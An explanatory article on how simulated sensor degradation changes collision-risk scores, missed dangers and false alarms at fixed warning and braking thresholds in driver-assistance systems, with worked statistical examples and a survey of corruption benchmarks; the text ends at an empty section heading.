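# Testing collision-risk predictions in driving systems under simulated sensor degradation and fixed decision thresholds

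## How a driving system turns sensor data into a warning or a braking decision

A collision-avoidance system monitors the road ahead of a car and, when a crash is close, alerts the driver (forward collision warning) or applies the brakes (automatic emergency braking). Software estimates the collision risk from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and the system acts when that estimate crosses a fixed value, the decision threshold. Dirt, fog, darkness or a failing component can worsen the sensor data while the threshold stays the same. Researchers imitate such faults in recorded or rendered data (simulated degradation) to see how the system's output changes.

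In May 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted a standard requiring both collision warning and automatic braking on new light vehicles. It confirmed the standard that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must brake for an imminent crash at up to 90 mph, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Most manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving them two more years. The agency cited tests in which systems struggled at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

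### One approach to a stopped car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tests warnings and automatic braking in the simplest case, a car approaching a stationary target. Its *Front crash prevention* describes the procedure, in which a technician drives toward the target at 31, 37 or 43 mph without touching the brake. The car earns points for giving a warning at least 2.1 seconds before the projected impact and for slowing substantially by itself.

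A car approaching a stationary car at 37 mph closes the gap by 16.5 metres a second. Its camera records the back of the stationary car as a patch of pixels that grows from frame to frame, and its radar receives an echo that gives distance and closing speed. A perception model, which is trained to turn sensor data into objects, distances and speeds, outputs something like "car, 60 metres, closing at 16.5 metres a second". The system divides the distance by the closing speed to get a time to collision of 3.6 seconds. *Collision Risk in Autonomous Vehicles* (Goudarzi and Hassanzadeh, 2024) defines time to collision as the time until contact at constant velocity, so it ignores any later braking or swerving. If the threshold is 2.1 seconds, the alarm sounds when the cars are about 35 metres apart.

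Whether that is early enough depends on speed. At a steady deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 23 metres to stop from 37 mph, which leaves the driver 0.7 seconds to react. From 43 mph, the same threshold leaves 0.5 seconds. The time to spare is T − v/2a, for a threshold T, a speed v and a deceleration a, so a fixed threshold leaves less time at higher speeds. Errors in the estimated distance or speed can reduce this already small margin.

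Warning and braking are separate decisions, and a change in the scene can affect one without affecting the other. In *Assessing the Effect of Test Target Offset on Forward Collision Warning*, Snyder, Forkenbrock and colleagues (2025) timed both on three cars from 2017 and 2018, taking braking to begin when deceleration reached 0.25 g. Shifting the target to the left or right of the lane's centre did not change when the warnings came. With cruise control off, it did change when braking began, and the effect differed from car to car, so a test that recorded only warnings would have missed it.

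The system can also fail before it calculates a time to collision. If the perception model does not detect the stopped car, the system has no distance or speed to use in the calculation, so it neither warns the driver nor brakes for the car. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2024) criticize risk methods of this type in *Online Collision Risk Estimation via Monocular Depth-Aware Object Detectors and Fuzzy Inference* because many of them assume perfect perception, even though the objects that the detector misses are more likely to matter for safety.

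### Where the risk estimate comes from

A time-to-collision rule computes risk from the distances and speeds of detected objects. A video model computes a collision-risk score, usually between 0 and 1, from dashcam frames without explicitly calculating distance or speed. A planner monitor estimates the chance that an automated car's planned path ends in a collision.

In *Deep Predictive Models for Collision Risk Assessment in Autonomous Driving*, Strickland, Fainekos and Ben Amor (2017) give an early example of scoring collision risk directly from images. They simulated two cars approaching an intersection, recorded five-frame sequences from up to three cameras on one of them, and trained a neural network to predict whether a collision would follow. The network was right about 82% of the time with three cameras and between 69% and 75% of the time with one. They trained a separate network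 for each camera arrangement, so the gap measures the benefit of extra cameras, not the effect of losing a camera in a working system. Adding the car's own speed, position and driving commands made no statistically detectable difference.

Strickland and his co-authors ran their collision-prediction network up to 1,000 times on the same images, each time with different connections switched off at random, and used the spread of the answers to measure the network's confidence. Sometimes the answers clustered tightly, sometimes they scattered, and sometimes they split into two groups, one predicting a collision and the other predicting none. A driver-assistance system could then give priority to predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, but this filter could hold back an uncertain alarm as easily as an uncertain all-clear. The 2017 experiments do not establish how much this matters, because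 the simulated world contained little besides the two cars and none of the tests degraded the images.

The later *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) provides 1,500 real dashcam clips. Half show normal driving. The other half are labelled positive and show collisions or near-collisions, so many positive clips contain no crash. Ten annotators marked the moment of each event and the earliest moment at which a driver should have intervened, which was 1.6 seconds earlier on average. Even the normal-driving clips are unusual, because hard braking or sudden acceleration triggered the recordings.

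Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence on planner monitors in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They attached monitors to four planners, programs that turn sensor data into a path for the next three seconds, without changing the planners. On recorded drives, they labelled a plan as a collision if it would bring the car within a metre of another road user, so the collisions were computed rather than real. They compared the monitors with a hand-written rule that checks whether any predicted object overlaps the planned path. The rule was fairly precise when it fired, but it scored only 45% to 61% of the collisions above zero. A threshold low enough to catch the rest would sound an alarm at every moment of the drive. The learned monitors ranked those remaining collisions better.

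### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a model scores 1,000 moments of driving, of which 100 come shortly before a collision. The counts here are invented.

| Collision-risk score | Dangerous moments | Harmless moments |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 55 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 6 | 200 |
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 4 | 600 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Recall, miss rate, false-alarm rate and precision can be calculated only after someone sets a threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, for example, the system catches 80 of the 100 dangers, so recall is 80% and the miss rate is 20%. It also raises an alarm in 45 of the 900 harmless moments, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of its 125 alarms, 80 are correct, so precision is 64%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% and increases precision to 85%, but the system then misses half the dangers.

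AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random dangerous moment scores higher than a random harmless one, and here it comes to 0.94 if ties within a row count as half. Average precision, or AP, also covers all thresholds at once. It moves down the table row by row and weights the precision at each step by the recall gained there:

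$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $R_n$ and $P_n$ are recall and precision at the nth threshold. The table gives 0.68. Now halve every score. The order of the cases stays the same, and so do AUROC and AP. But no score reaches 0.6 any more, and the alarm never sounds.

AP and precision also depend on how rare danger is. Multiplying the harmless column by ten leaves recall, false-alarm rate and AUROC unchanged but lowers precision at 0.6 from 64% to 15% and AP from 0.68 to 0.23. Xiong and colleagues' better monitor, attached to one of their planners, had an AUROC of 90% on recorded drives and 87% in a simulator of dangerous scenes. Its AP rose from 62% to 88%, because about 8% of the recorded moments were positive, compared with about half of the simulated ones. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) reports an AP on the Nexar clips of 0.919 half a second before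 the event and 0.854 a second earlier. These scores are strong, but the collection is rich in near-crashes, so they do not show what share of alarms would be correct on an ordinary commute.

A monitor can catch a smaller share of collisions at a fixed threshold even when its AUROC is about the same. Between 11% and 21% of the collisions in the recorded drives involved an object that the planner had failed to detect. On these collisions, the simpler of the two monitors had an AUROC of 82% to 89%, about the same as on collisions with detected objects. But with the threshold set to allow a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught a smaller share of the collisions with undetected objects on all four planners.

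Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Measuring it requires grouping similar scores but not choosing a threshold. In the table, 30 of the 66 moments with scores between 0.6 and 0.8 were dangerous (45%), whereas about 70% would have been if the model were calibrated. A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated, which matters when choosing a threshold.

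False-alarm rates per moment also need to be converted into rates per drive. At one decision a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means 180 wrong decisions an hour, though several in a row may amount to one alarm. Xiong and colleagues merged such runs into single events. When they allowed one false alarm every two minutes, their better monitor caught 34% to 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planner. Allowing one every 30 seconds raised this to 71% to 84%. Drivers would not tolerate either rate. A rate of about one false alarm an hour would be relevant to a product, but Xiong and colleagues point out that their 50 minutes of test driving cannot measure a rate that low.

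### What each error costs

A missed hazard can lead to a crash, but a false alarm can also cause harm. Moura and colleagues write that an unnecessary intervention can create a new risk, such as sudden braking. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a report from the trucking press, describes an investigation that the regulator opened in 2023 after 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks had braked with no obstacle on the road. Some came to a complete stop in the travel lane. False warnings cause harm more slowly, because a driver who has heard too many of them ignores the real one or turns the system off.

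If the score is a calibrated probability p, the trade has a simple form. An alarm is worth raising when p times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, that is, when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be a collision probability of 0.05. A needless beep does far less harm than a needless emergency stop on a motorway, which is a good reason to set the warning threshold lower than the braking threshold.

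In practice, engineers often set thresholds with a statistical rule. For their braking tests, Xiong and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. In the table, this rule lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4, so the system catches ten more dangers but raises 55 more false alarms. Any such rule implicitly weighs missed dangers against false alarms. It also depends on the data the engineers had when they set the threshold, which were mostly or entirely clean.

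### Worse input, hostile input and strange scenes

Sensor degradation means that the data about a scene get worse while the scene stays the same. Goudarzi and Hassanzadeh mention rain or fog on a windscreen, which smears the lights of other cars, and vibration, which blurs the camera image. Deliberate attacks and unfamiliar scenes are separate problems that are not covered here. In an attack, somebody designs the disturbance to fool the model, so the result depends on that person's skill and knowledge of the system. In an unfamiliar scene, the sensors are healthy but the content is unusual, such as an overturned trailer in a perfectly sharp image.

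Test sets do not always separate sensor degradation from unfamiliar scenes. Liao and colleagues ran their risk monitor on ordinary scenes, night scenes, scenes with rare objects, and scenes with added rain, snow or random noise. The added rain, snow and noise are simulated degradation, while the rare objects make a scene unfamiliar. Night scenes are partly both, since the camera collects less light and the street looks different. Methods that flag any input unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection) make the two even harder to separate. Xiong and colleagues, drawing on a survey of such monitors, add that whether an input is unusual does not determine whether it is dangerous.

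Researchers disagree about what a robustness test should measure when sensor data get worse. Many measure accuracy under a standard set of corruptions, which are simulated degradations such as fog or blur at graded severity levels, so that they can compare models. Others keep the decision threshold that the car will use and count missed dangers and false alarms. A third group runs the degraded system in a closed-loop simulation, where its braking changes what the sensors record next, and counts collisions. A fourth group thinks the test should check whether the system detects that its sensors have degraded and warns the driver or switches to a safer mode in time.

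## What noise does to a risk score at a fixed threshold

A simple model of the scores shows how these groups can test the same system and reach different verdicts. Suppose a perception model's collision-risk scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 in harmless moments, a mean of 2 in dangerous ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds 1. The numbers here and in all the worked examples that follow are illustrative.

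The alarm sounds in 84% of the dangerous moments and 16% of the harmless ones. To get the AUROC, Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki give a closed formula for two bell curves in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (2024):

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and spread of the dangerous scores, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are those of the harmless scores, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The formula gives 0.92 and does not include the threshold.

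### Three ways to degrade the scores

Degraded sensor data could lower all the scores, bring the two groups closer together, or scatter both groups more widely. The threshold is 1 throughout the table. Precision is calculated on the assumption that one moment in ten is dangerous.

| Change to the scores | Recall | False-alarm rate | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 84% | 16% | 0.92 | 37% |
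| Both means fall by 1 | 50% | 2% | 0.92 | 71% |
| Gap between the means halves | 50% | 16% | 0.76 | 26% |
| Both spreads double | 69% | 31% | 0.76 | 20% |

When the mean scores for dangerous and harmless moments both fall by 1, the system misses half the dangers instead of one in six. AUROC stays at 0.92 because the order of the cases is unchanged, and precision nearly doubles because the remaining alarms come from the highest scores. A test that reported only AUROC and precision would therefore make the system look better in fog than in clear weather. If both means rise by 1 instead, AUROC is still 0.92 and recall rises to 98%, but the system raises an alarm in half of all harmless moments.

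Halving the gap and doubling the spreads both reduce AUROC to 0.76, but the driver would notice a big difference between them. With the smaller gap, the system misses half the dangers and gives no more false alarms than before. With the wider spreads, it misses less than a third of the dangers, but false alarms almost double.

The two cases also have the same ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and therefore the same area under it (the AUROC). *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* shows that the ROC curve for two bell curves of equal spread depends only on the gap divided by the spread. That ratio falls from 2 to 1 in both cases. The fixed threshold puts the system at a different point on the curve in each case.

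Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, note that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged. They propose reporting how much recall and the false-alarm rate change between two datasets at the same threshold, averaged over all thresholds. This measure would detect the downward shift that AUROC misses. But the average gives the deployed threshold no special weight, so small changes at other thresholds can hide a large change there.

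### Why scores move together

Breast screening provides a clear measured example of such a shift. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, 2023) set a cancer detector's threshold on images from one make of scanner, then ran the detector at that threshold on images from three other makes. AUROC changed little on all three, but the balance between missed cancers and false alarms changed substantially.

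On one scanner, Youden's J (recall minus the false-alarm rate) was only 0.295. The researchers then remapped the scores, without using any diagnoses, so that their distribution matched the original scanner's, and J rose to 0.651. Because this remapping keeps the cases in the same order, the detector had already ranked the images well, and the loss came from the misplaced threshold.

Remapping the scores barely changed J on the other two scanners (from 0.599 to 0.594 and from 0.644 to 0.640), although the balance of errors had shifted there too. Near its maximum, J changes little when a system trades missed cases for false alarms. Likewise, lowering both means of the bell curves by 0.5 reduces recall from 84% to 69% but J only from 0.68 to 0.62. So a measure that merges the two kinds of error into one number can understate a shift even if it uses the deployed threshold.

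Scanners differ from dirty windscreens, so the breast-screening results don't show how large the shift would be in a car, but there is some reason to expect one. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested neural networks on inputs that differed more and more from their training data, including artificially corrupted images. Across eight datasets, the outputs drifted towards a constant, roughly the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so fixed terms inside the network increasingly determined the output. The pattern had exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network.

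For a model that outputs a collision probability, that best guess is the share of dangerous examples in its training data. If collision models behave the same way, which Kang and colleagues did not test, the effect of heavy degradation would depend on how engineers assembled the training set. If half the training clips showed danger, the model's output would drift towards 0.5, so it would stop raising alarms at a threshold of 0.6 and raise them continuously at a threshold of 0.4. If 8% of the clips showed danger, the output would drift towards 0.08 and the model would stop raising alarms at either threshold.

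A partial drift can be enough to do this. If every score in the bell-curve model moves halfway to 0, the gap and the spreads both halve. Recall is then 50%, the false-alarm rate 2% and AUROC 0.92, the same as for the downward shift.

### Noise in a time-to-collision rule

Systems that calculate a time to collision have no learned risk score to shift, but errors in distance and speed have a similar effect. For example, a car 30 metres behind a stationary one and closing at 15 metres a second has a true time to collision of 2 seconds, so an alarm with a threshold of 2.5 seconds should sound. The camera system in *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) gives its first warning below 2.0 seconds, so this threshold is in a realistic range. Suppose the measured distance d and measured speed v have independent errors, with standard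 deviations of 3 metres and 2 metres a second.

The ratio of two noisy numbers has an awkward distribution. Multiplying out avoids it, as long as the measured closing speed is positive:

$$\frac{d}{v} < 2.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d - 2.5\,v < 0$$

If the errors in d and v are normally distributed, so is the quantity on the right. Its mean is 30 − 37.5 = −7.5 metres. Its variance is 3² + 2.5² × 2² = 34, which gives a standard deviation of 5.8 metres. The alarm fires with probability Φ(7.5/5.8), or about 0.90. If both errors double, the standard deviation becomes 11.7 metres and the probability falls to 0.74.

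At 45 metres the true time to collision is 3 seconds and an alarm would be false. The mean is now +7.5 metres, so the false-alarm probability is 0.10 with the original errors and 0.26 with the doubled ones. The same calculation gives the alarm probability at other distances:

| Distance | True time to collision | Alarm probability, original errors | Alarm probability, doubled errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
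| 20 m | 1.3 s | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| 30 m | 2.0 s | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 37.5 m | 2.5 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 45 m | 3.0 s | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 55 m | 3.7 s | 0.001 | 0.07 |

Noise makes the boundary between alarm and no alarm less sharp. It does not change the chance of an alarm exactly at the threshold, and it causes few missed alarms when the danger is extreme. The largest relative change is in the clearly harmless cases, where the chance of a false alarm at 55 metres rises about fiftyfold. These cases are far more common in ordinary driving than any others in the table.

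Speed error matters more than distance error here, since it contributes 25 of the 34 units of variance. Its variance is weighted by the square of the threshold, so a system that warns earlier depends even more on measuring speed well. *Designing the Waveform Bandwidth and Time Duration of Automotive Radars* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a radar-based warning system whose performance similarly depends on a weighted sum of the variances of distance and speed. For a radar with a reasonably strong signal, both variances are inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, so both errors double when that ratio falls to a quarter.

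A consistent error can do more damage than a random one. If degradation makes the system overestimate every distance by 25%, it measures 30 metres as 37.5, and the alarm probability drops to about 0.50 even though the scatter hasn't increased. This is the time-to-collision equivalent of the downward shift in the bell curves.

### Requiring several alarms in a row

Engineers can suppress brief errors by requiring the alarm condition to hold in several consecutive frames. Suppose the system with doubled errors requires three such frames, close enough together that the distance hardly changes. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, the probability of an alarm at 30 metres falls from 0.74 to 0.74³, or about 0.41. If the same error persists through all three frames, the probability stays at 0.74. Partly correlated noise gives a probability between these two values.

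Those figures cover a single set of three frames, but a real system keeps processing new ones. The figures below cover ten frames, or one second at ten frames a second, and hold the distance constant for simplicity. With independent noise, the chance of at least one run of three alarms at 30 metres is 91%, so the rule mostly delays the warning. At 45 metres, a system that reacted to any single frame would give a false alarm within the second 95% of the time, and the three-frame rule reduces this to 11%. With a persistent error, the rule makes no difference. The system sounds a false alarm in 26% of cases with or without it, and misses the same 26% of dangers in the tenth frame as in the first. It can detect those dangers only as the distance shrinks.

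Electronic noise in a camera changes with every frame, but mud on the lens stays in place. A test that adds new random noise to each frame will therefore overstate how well a persistence rule suppresses false alarms caused by mud. It will also show warnings as delayed when mud would cause the system to miss them.

The system's processing can turn brief errors into lasting ones. Suppose a camera system calculated speed by subtracting two distance readings taken a tenth of a second apart, each with an independent error of 3 metres. The speed would have an error of about 42 metres a second, too large for the estimate to be useful. Such systems therefore smooth their estimates over many frames, so a bad reading affects the estimate for some time afterwards.

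The camera system in *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) combines a filter with a dead zone for small closing speeds, so that jitter between frames does not make a parked car appear to approach. In field use, the system raised no alarms for stationary or receding vehicles, though this was a qualitative check before any threshold tuning. It processed about one frame a second, so three alarms in a row would take two seconds, which is all the time available in the 30-metre example.

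There is little road data on persistence. In 2002 Jansson and Gustafsson, in *A Probabilistic Approach to Collision Risk Estimation for Passenger Vehicles*, described a Volvo that braked automatically using a radar and a lidar, each updating ten times a second. They drove it in real traffic with the braking disabled and recorded when it would have braked. The unnecessary interventions seemed to come from erroneous measurements, false targets or poor initial estimates of new objects. They found no obvious case of an unnecessary intervention for an object the system had been tracking for longer.

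That favours waiting for more frames, at least when the sensors are clean and working. In *Probabilistic Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lefèvre, Bajcsy and Laugier let the system postpone its decision so that it can collect more information. Waiting helps only if the next frame brings new information, and an error that mud causes in one frame will probably recur in the next.

### Objects that never reach the risk calculation

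At 30 metres the mean lies on the alarm side of the threshold, so with bell-shaped errors the alarm probability in this model never falls below 50%, however large the noise grows. The model assumes that the system always has an estimate of distance and speed. Real perception can miss a car entirely, in which case there is no estimate and the alarm probability for that car is zero.

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer et al., 2023) gives the example of a radar that detects an obstacle the camera misses, while the system trusts the camera and discards the radar reading. The paper's remedy is to construct a plausible alternative scene that contains the obstacle and estimate how likely that scene is to be dangerous when the perceived scene is not. This requires some evidence that the obstacle exists, so if every sensor misses it, there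 may be nothing to build the alternative scene from.

Liao and colleagues handle misses more bluntly. Their risk monitor compares the detector's objects with those in a separate depth map and gives the worst possible score to any nearby object that appears only in the depth map, so a missed car raises the estimated risk. But the monitor computes the depth map from the same camera image, so a smear on the lens could remove the car from both.

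Detection usually has its own threshold. A camera-based detector assigns each candidate object a confidence and discards those below a cut-off, while a radar compares echo strength with a set level. The time-to-collision threshold then applies only to the objects that remain. Ruan and colleagues describe this sequence of detection, estimation and decision, but they analyze only the errors that arise after an object has been detected.

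To see how the two thresholds combine, suppose the confidence for a real car has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1, with a cut-off at 1. The detector then finds the car in 84% of frames. At 30 metres with the original errors, the chance of an alarm in a given frame is 0.84 × 0.90, or 76%. If degradation lowers the mean confidence by 1 and doubles the distance and speed errors, that chance falls to 0.50 × 0.74, or 37%. If the frames are independent, the chance of three alarms in a row falls from 44% to 5%.

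Multiplying the stages like this assumes that they fail independently, but a weak signal can make an object both harder to detect and harder to locate accurately. Ruan and colleagues note that radar detection depends mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio, which also determines the size of the measurement errors. In a test, if the detector discards the objects with the weakest signals, the average distance error among the remaining objects can stay small, or even shrink, while the system misses more cars.

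Lowering the detector's cut-off brings back some of the lost objects but also lets through more false candidates, such as reflections. Suppose that false candidates still have a mean confidence of 0. A cut-off of 0 restores detection to 84%, but it also raises the share of false candidates let through from 16% to 50%. The system then estimates a distance and a speed for each of these, and some will have a short time to collision. Changing the cut-off therefore changes what crosses the risk threshold, even though the threshold itself stays fixed.

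When two sensors must agree, a missed detection by either one can prevent braking. Jansson and Gustafsson's car braked only for obstacles that both the radar and the lidar had detected, which helped reject spurious echoes. In their crash tests against an inflatable car, the lidar sometimes failed to detect the target and the car did not brake. If each sensor independently detects an obstacle 90% of the time, both do so 81% of the time. If one drops to 50% while the other stays at 90%, joint detection falls to 45%.

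### Costs and lost calibration

The cost-minimising threshold, $C_{\text{false}}/(C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}})$, is valid only if the score is a true probability and correct decisions cost nothing. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives such thresholds for decisions in general by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. In braking, a correct decision can still leave a cost. Jansson and Gustafsson's prototype reduced the impact speed by 10 to 17 km/h but did not prevent the crash. If the cost remaining after a correct intervention is $C_{\text{hit}}$, the denominator becomes $C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}-C_{\text{hit}}$, and the best threshold is higher.

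In the bell-curve model, where one moment in ten is dangerous, a score of 1 means a 10% probability of danger, because the two curves are equally high there. A threshold of 1 is therefore the best choice if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The next table shows the weighted total of errors in 1,000 moments under each degradation, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 9.

| Change to the scores | Probability of danger at a score of 1 | Cost with threshold at 1 | Cost with the best threshold |
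|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10% | 286 | 286 |
| Both means fall by 1 | 45% | 470 | 286 |
| Gap between the means halves | 15% | 593 | 555 |
| Both spreads double | 10% | 555 | 555 |

After the downward shift, a score that used to correspond to a 10% chance of danger corresponds to 45%, and the system waits far too long. Moving the threshold to 0 would remove all of the extra loss. When the gap halves, moving the threshold removes only 38 of the 307 extra units of loss, because the scores carry less information. When the spreads double, a threshold of 1 is still the best available, so no change of threshold can reduce the loss. AUROC is a poor guide to the driver's current loss because it doesn't change after the downward shift, the one case where the misplaced threshold causes all of the extra loss.

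Doubling the spreads changes the probability of danger at every score except 1. Suppose the same system warns at a score of 1 and brakes at 2. On clean data, a score of 2 means a 45% chance of danger. With doubled spreads it means 15%, so the car brakes on much weaker evidence than its designers intended, while the probability at the warning threshold stays the same. A calibration check averaged over all scores could miss this, so each threshold needs its own check.

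AUROC cannot replace that check. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that AUROC is equivalent to accuracy averaged over different proportions of positive cases, with the model's own scores determining the weights. AUROC also ignores calibration and doesn't allow separate costs for false positives and false negatives.

Elkan discusses a type of classifier whose probabilities are too extreme but whose ranking tends to be correct, and recommends finding a new threshold empirically. This works when the distortion is known and stable. Doing it for a car would require labelled dangerous moments for each kind and degree of sensor degradation, and such moments are rare even in clear weather.

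Elkan also gives a formula for correcting probabilities when danger is more or less common than in the training data. For example, a model trained on clips of which half show danger might output 0.6. On a road where one moment in a thousand is dangerous, the corrected probability is about 0.0015. The correction is exact only if dangerous and harmless moments each look the same as they did in training, and sensor degradation changes how both look.

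A system can also account for its own measurement errors. Jansson and Gustafsson's did this by calculating a collision probability from the estimated uncertainty in each object's position. In the time-to-collision example, suppose the system measures 30 metres and 15 metres a second and has no other information. With the original errors, it would calculate a probability of 0.90 that the true time to collision is below 2.5 seconds. If the errors doubled and the system accounted for the change, the probability would fall to 0.74, and the system would not brake at a threshold of 0.85. For a reading of 45 metres, the probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.26, enough to trigger a warning at a threshold of 0.2. A correctly calibrated system with fixed thresholds would warn more often and brake less often in bad conditions. A system that did not account for the doubled errors would still calculate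 0.90 and 0.10 from the same readings, both incorrectly.

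## The case for testing accuracy under a standard set of corruptions

The shifts and spreads in the worked examples so far were assumptions. To learn how a real perception model's output changes, researchers have to give it degraded data, and they can't record the same near-collision once in clear air, once in fog and once with a failing lidar. Most of them therefore use software to degrade recordings that people have already labelled. The labels still apply because adding simulated fog, for example, doesn't change where the cars are.

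Researchers can test accuracy under a standard set of corruptions without recording new drives. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied eight types of corruption at three severity levels to the validation recordings of several driving datasets, producing 24 degraded copies of each lidar scan. For nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, 6,019 scans became 144,456, all of which used the existing labels.

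The bigger advantage is that each corrupted frame can be compared with its clean original. If a model finds a car in the clean frame and misses it in the foggy copy, the fog must have caused the miss. A real drive in fog also differs from a drive in sunshine in its traffic, speed and time of day, so a fall in accuracy could have several causes. With simulated fog, testers also know how strong the fog is and can test a competing model or a later version under the same conditions.

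### From photographs to driving scenes

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, established this approach with ImageNet-C, a degraded copy of the validation photographs from ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. They applied 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as compression), each at five severity levels. They wanted to measure average performance under ordinary disturbances, whereas most robustness research at the time studied deliberate attacks, which show worst-case performance.

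They also discouraged researchers from training on the test corruptions, because the aim was to measure how models cope with unfamiliar degradation. Earlier work had found that training on one type of blur didn't carry over to other types.

Driving researchers then defined standard corruptions for their own sensors. Robo3D covers lidar, and RoboBEV covers images from a car's several cameras. A 2023 benchmark by Dong, Kang and colleagues includes a version of KITTI, an older driving dataset, with 20 corruptions at five levels. MultiCorrupt (2024) has ten kinds of degradation for systems that combine camera and lidar. Robo3D and the 2023 benchmark each include a test set called KITTI-C, but with different corruptions, so two KITTI-C scores may not be comparable.

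### Degrading a camera image

To imitate electronic noise, a program adds an independent random number from a bell curve to every pixel (Gaussian noise). Photon noise, also called shot noise, has a different cause. Light arrives in discrete photons, so a pixel that collects few of them gives an unreliable reading. If x is the true brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 1, and a fully bright pixel collects N photons, the degraded value is

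$$\tilde{x} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad k \sim \text{Poisson}(N x)$$

where k is the random number of photons that arrive. The error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{x/N}$, and a smaller N means a higher severity. With N = 100, a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) has a typical error of 0.07, or 14% of its value. For a dark pixel (x = 0.05) the error is only 0.02, but that is 45% of its value, so a dark car at night suffers much more than a white one.

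A simple simulation of low light multiplies all the pixel values by a factor below 1 and then adds noise. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, over a disc for an out-of-focus lens or along a line for a moving camera. Hendrycks and Dietterich simulated fog with a random cloud pattern that differed for every photograph. In *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated a faulty camera by dropping some of its frames, and a failed one by removing all its images.

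A corruption test does not always isolate one cause perfectly. ImageNet-C, for example, stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a model tested on Gaussian noise is also tested on slight compression.

### Degrading a lidar scan

A lidar scan is a list of points, each with three coordinates and an intensity, so the recipes delete, move or dim points. Kong and colleagues imitate dust or insects on the sensor by deleting every point from randomly chosen laser beams. For crosstalk, which is interference from another car's lidar, they move a percentage of the points, each by a large random offset. Dark cars reflect laser light poorly, so the recipe for incomplete echoes deletes a percentage of the points on vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles. The labelled boxes stay in place, so the detector has to find the same objects from fewer points.

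Fog both weakens the echo from an object and sends back an echo of its own. For an object at distance R, the weakened intensity is

$$i_{\text{hard}} = i\,e^{-2\alpha R}$$

where i is the original intensity and α measures how strongly the fog absorbs and scatters light. The 2 is there because the pulse travels out and back. With α = 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres, a point at 30 metres keeps 17% of its intensity and a point at 60 metres keeps 3%. The program then calculates the strongest echo from the fog along the same beam, $i_{\text{soft}}$, and keeps whichever is stronger:

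$$\text{new point} = \begin{cases} \text{position of the fog echo, intensity } i_{\text{soft}} & \text{if } i_{\text{soft}} > i_{\text{hard}} \\ \text{original position, intensity } i_{\text{hard}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A distant car therefore loses points, while false points appear in the air. Whether this resembles real fog closely enough is a separate question.

These recipes produce the different kinds of failure that affect a time-to-collision rule. Missing beams and incomplete echoes can make a car disappear before the system calculates anything. Crosstalk and fog add false candidates. Lidar motion blur, which Kong and colleagues imitate by shifting every point by a small random amount, adds error to the measured distance.

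### Degrading two sensors at once

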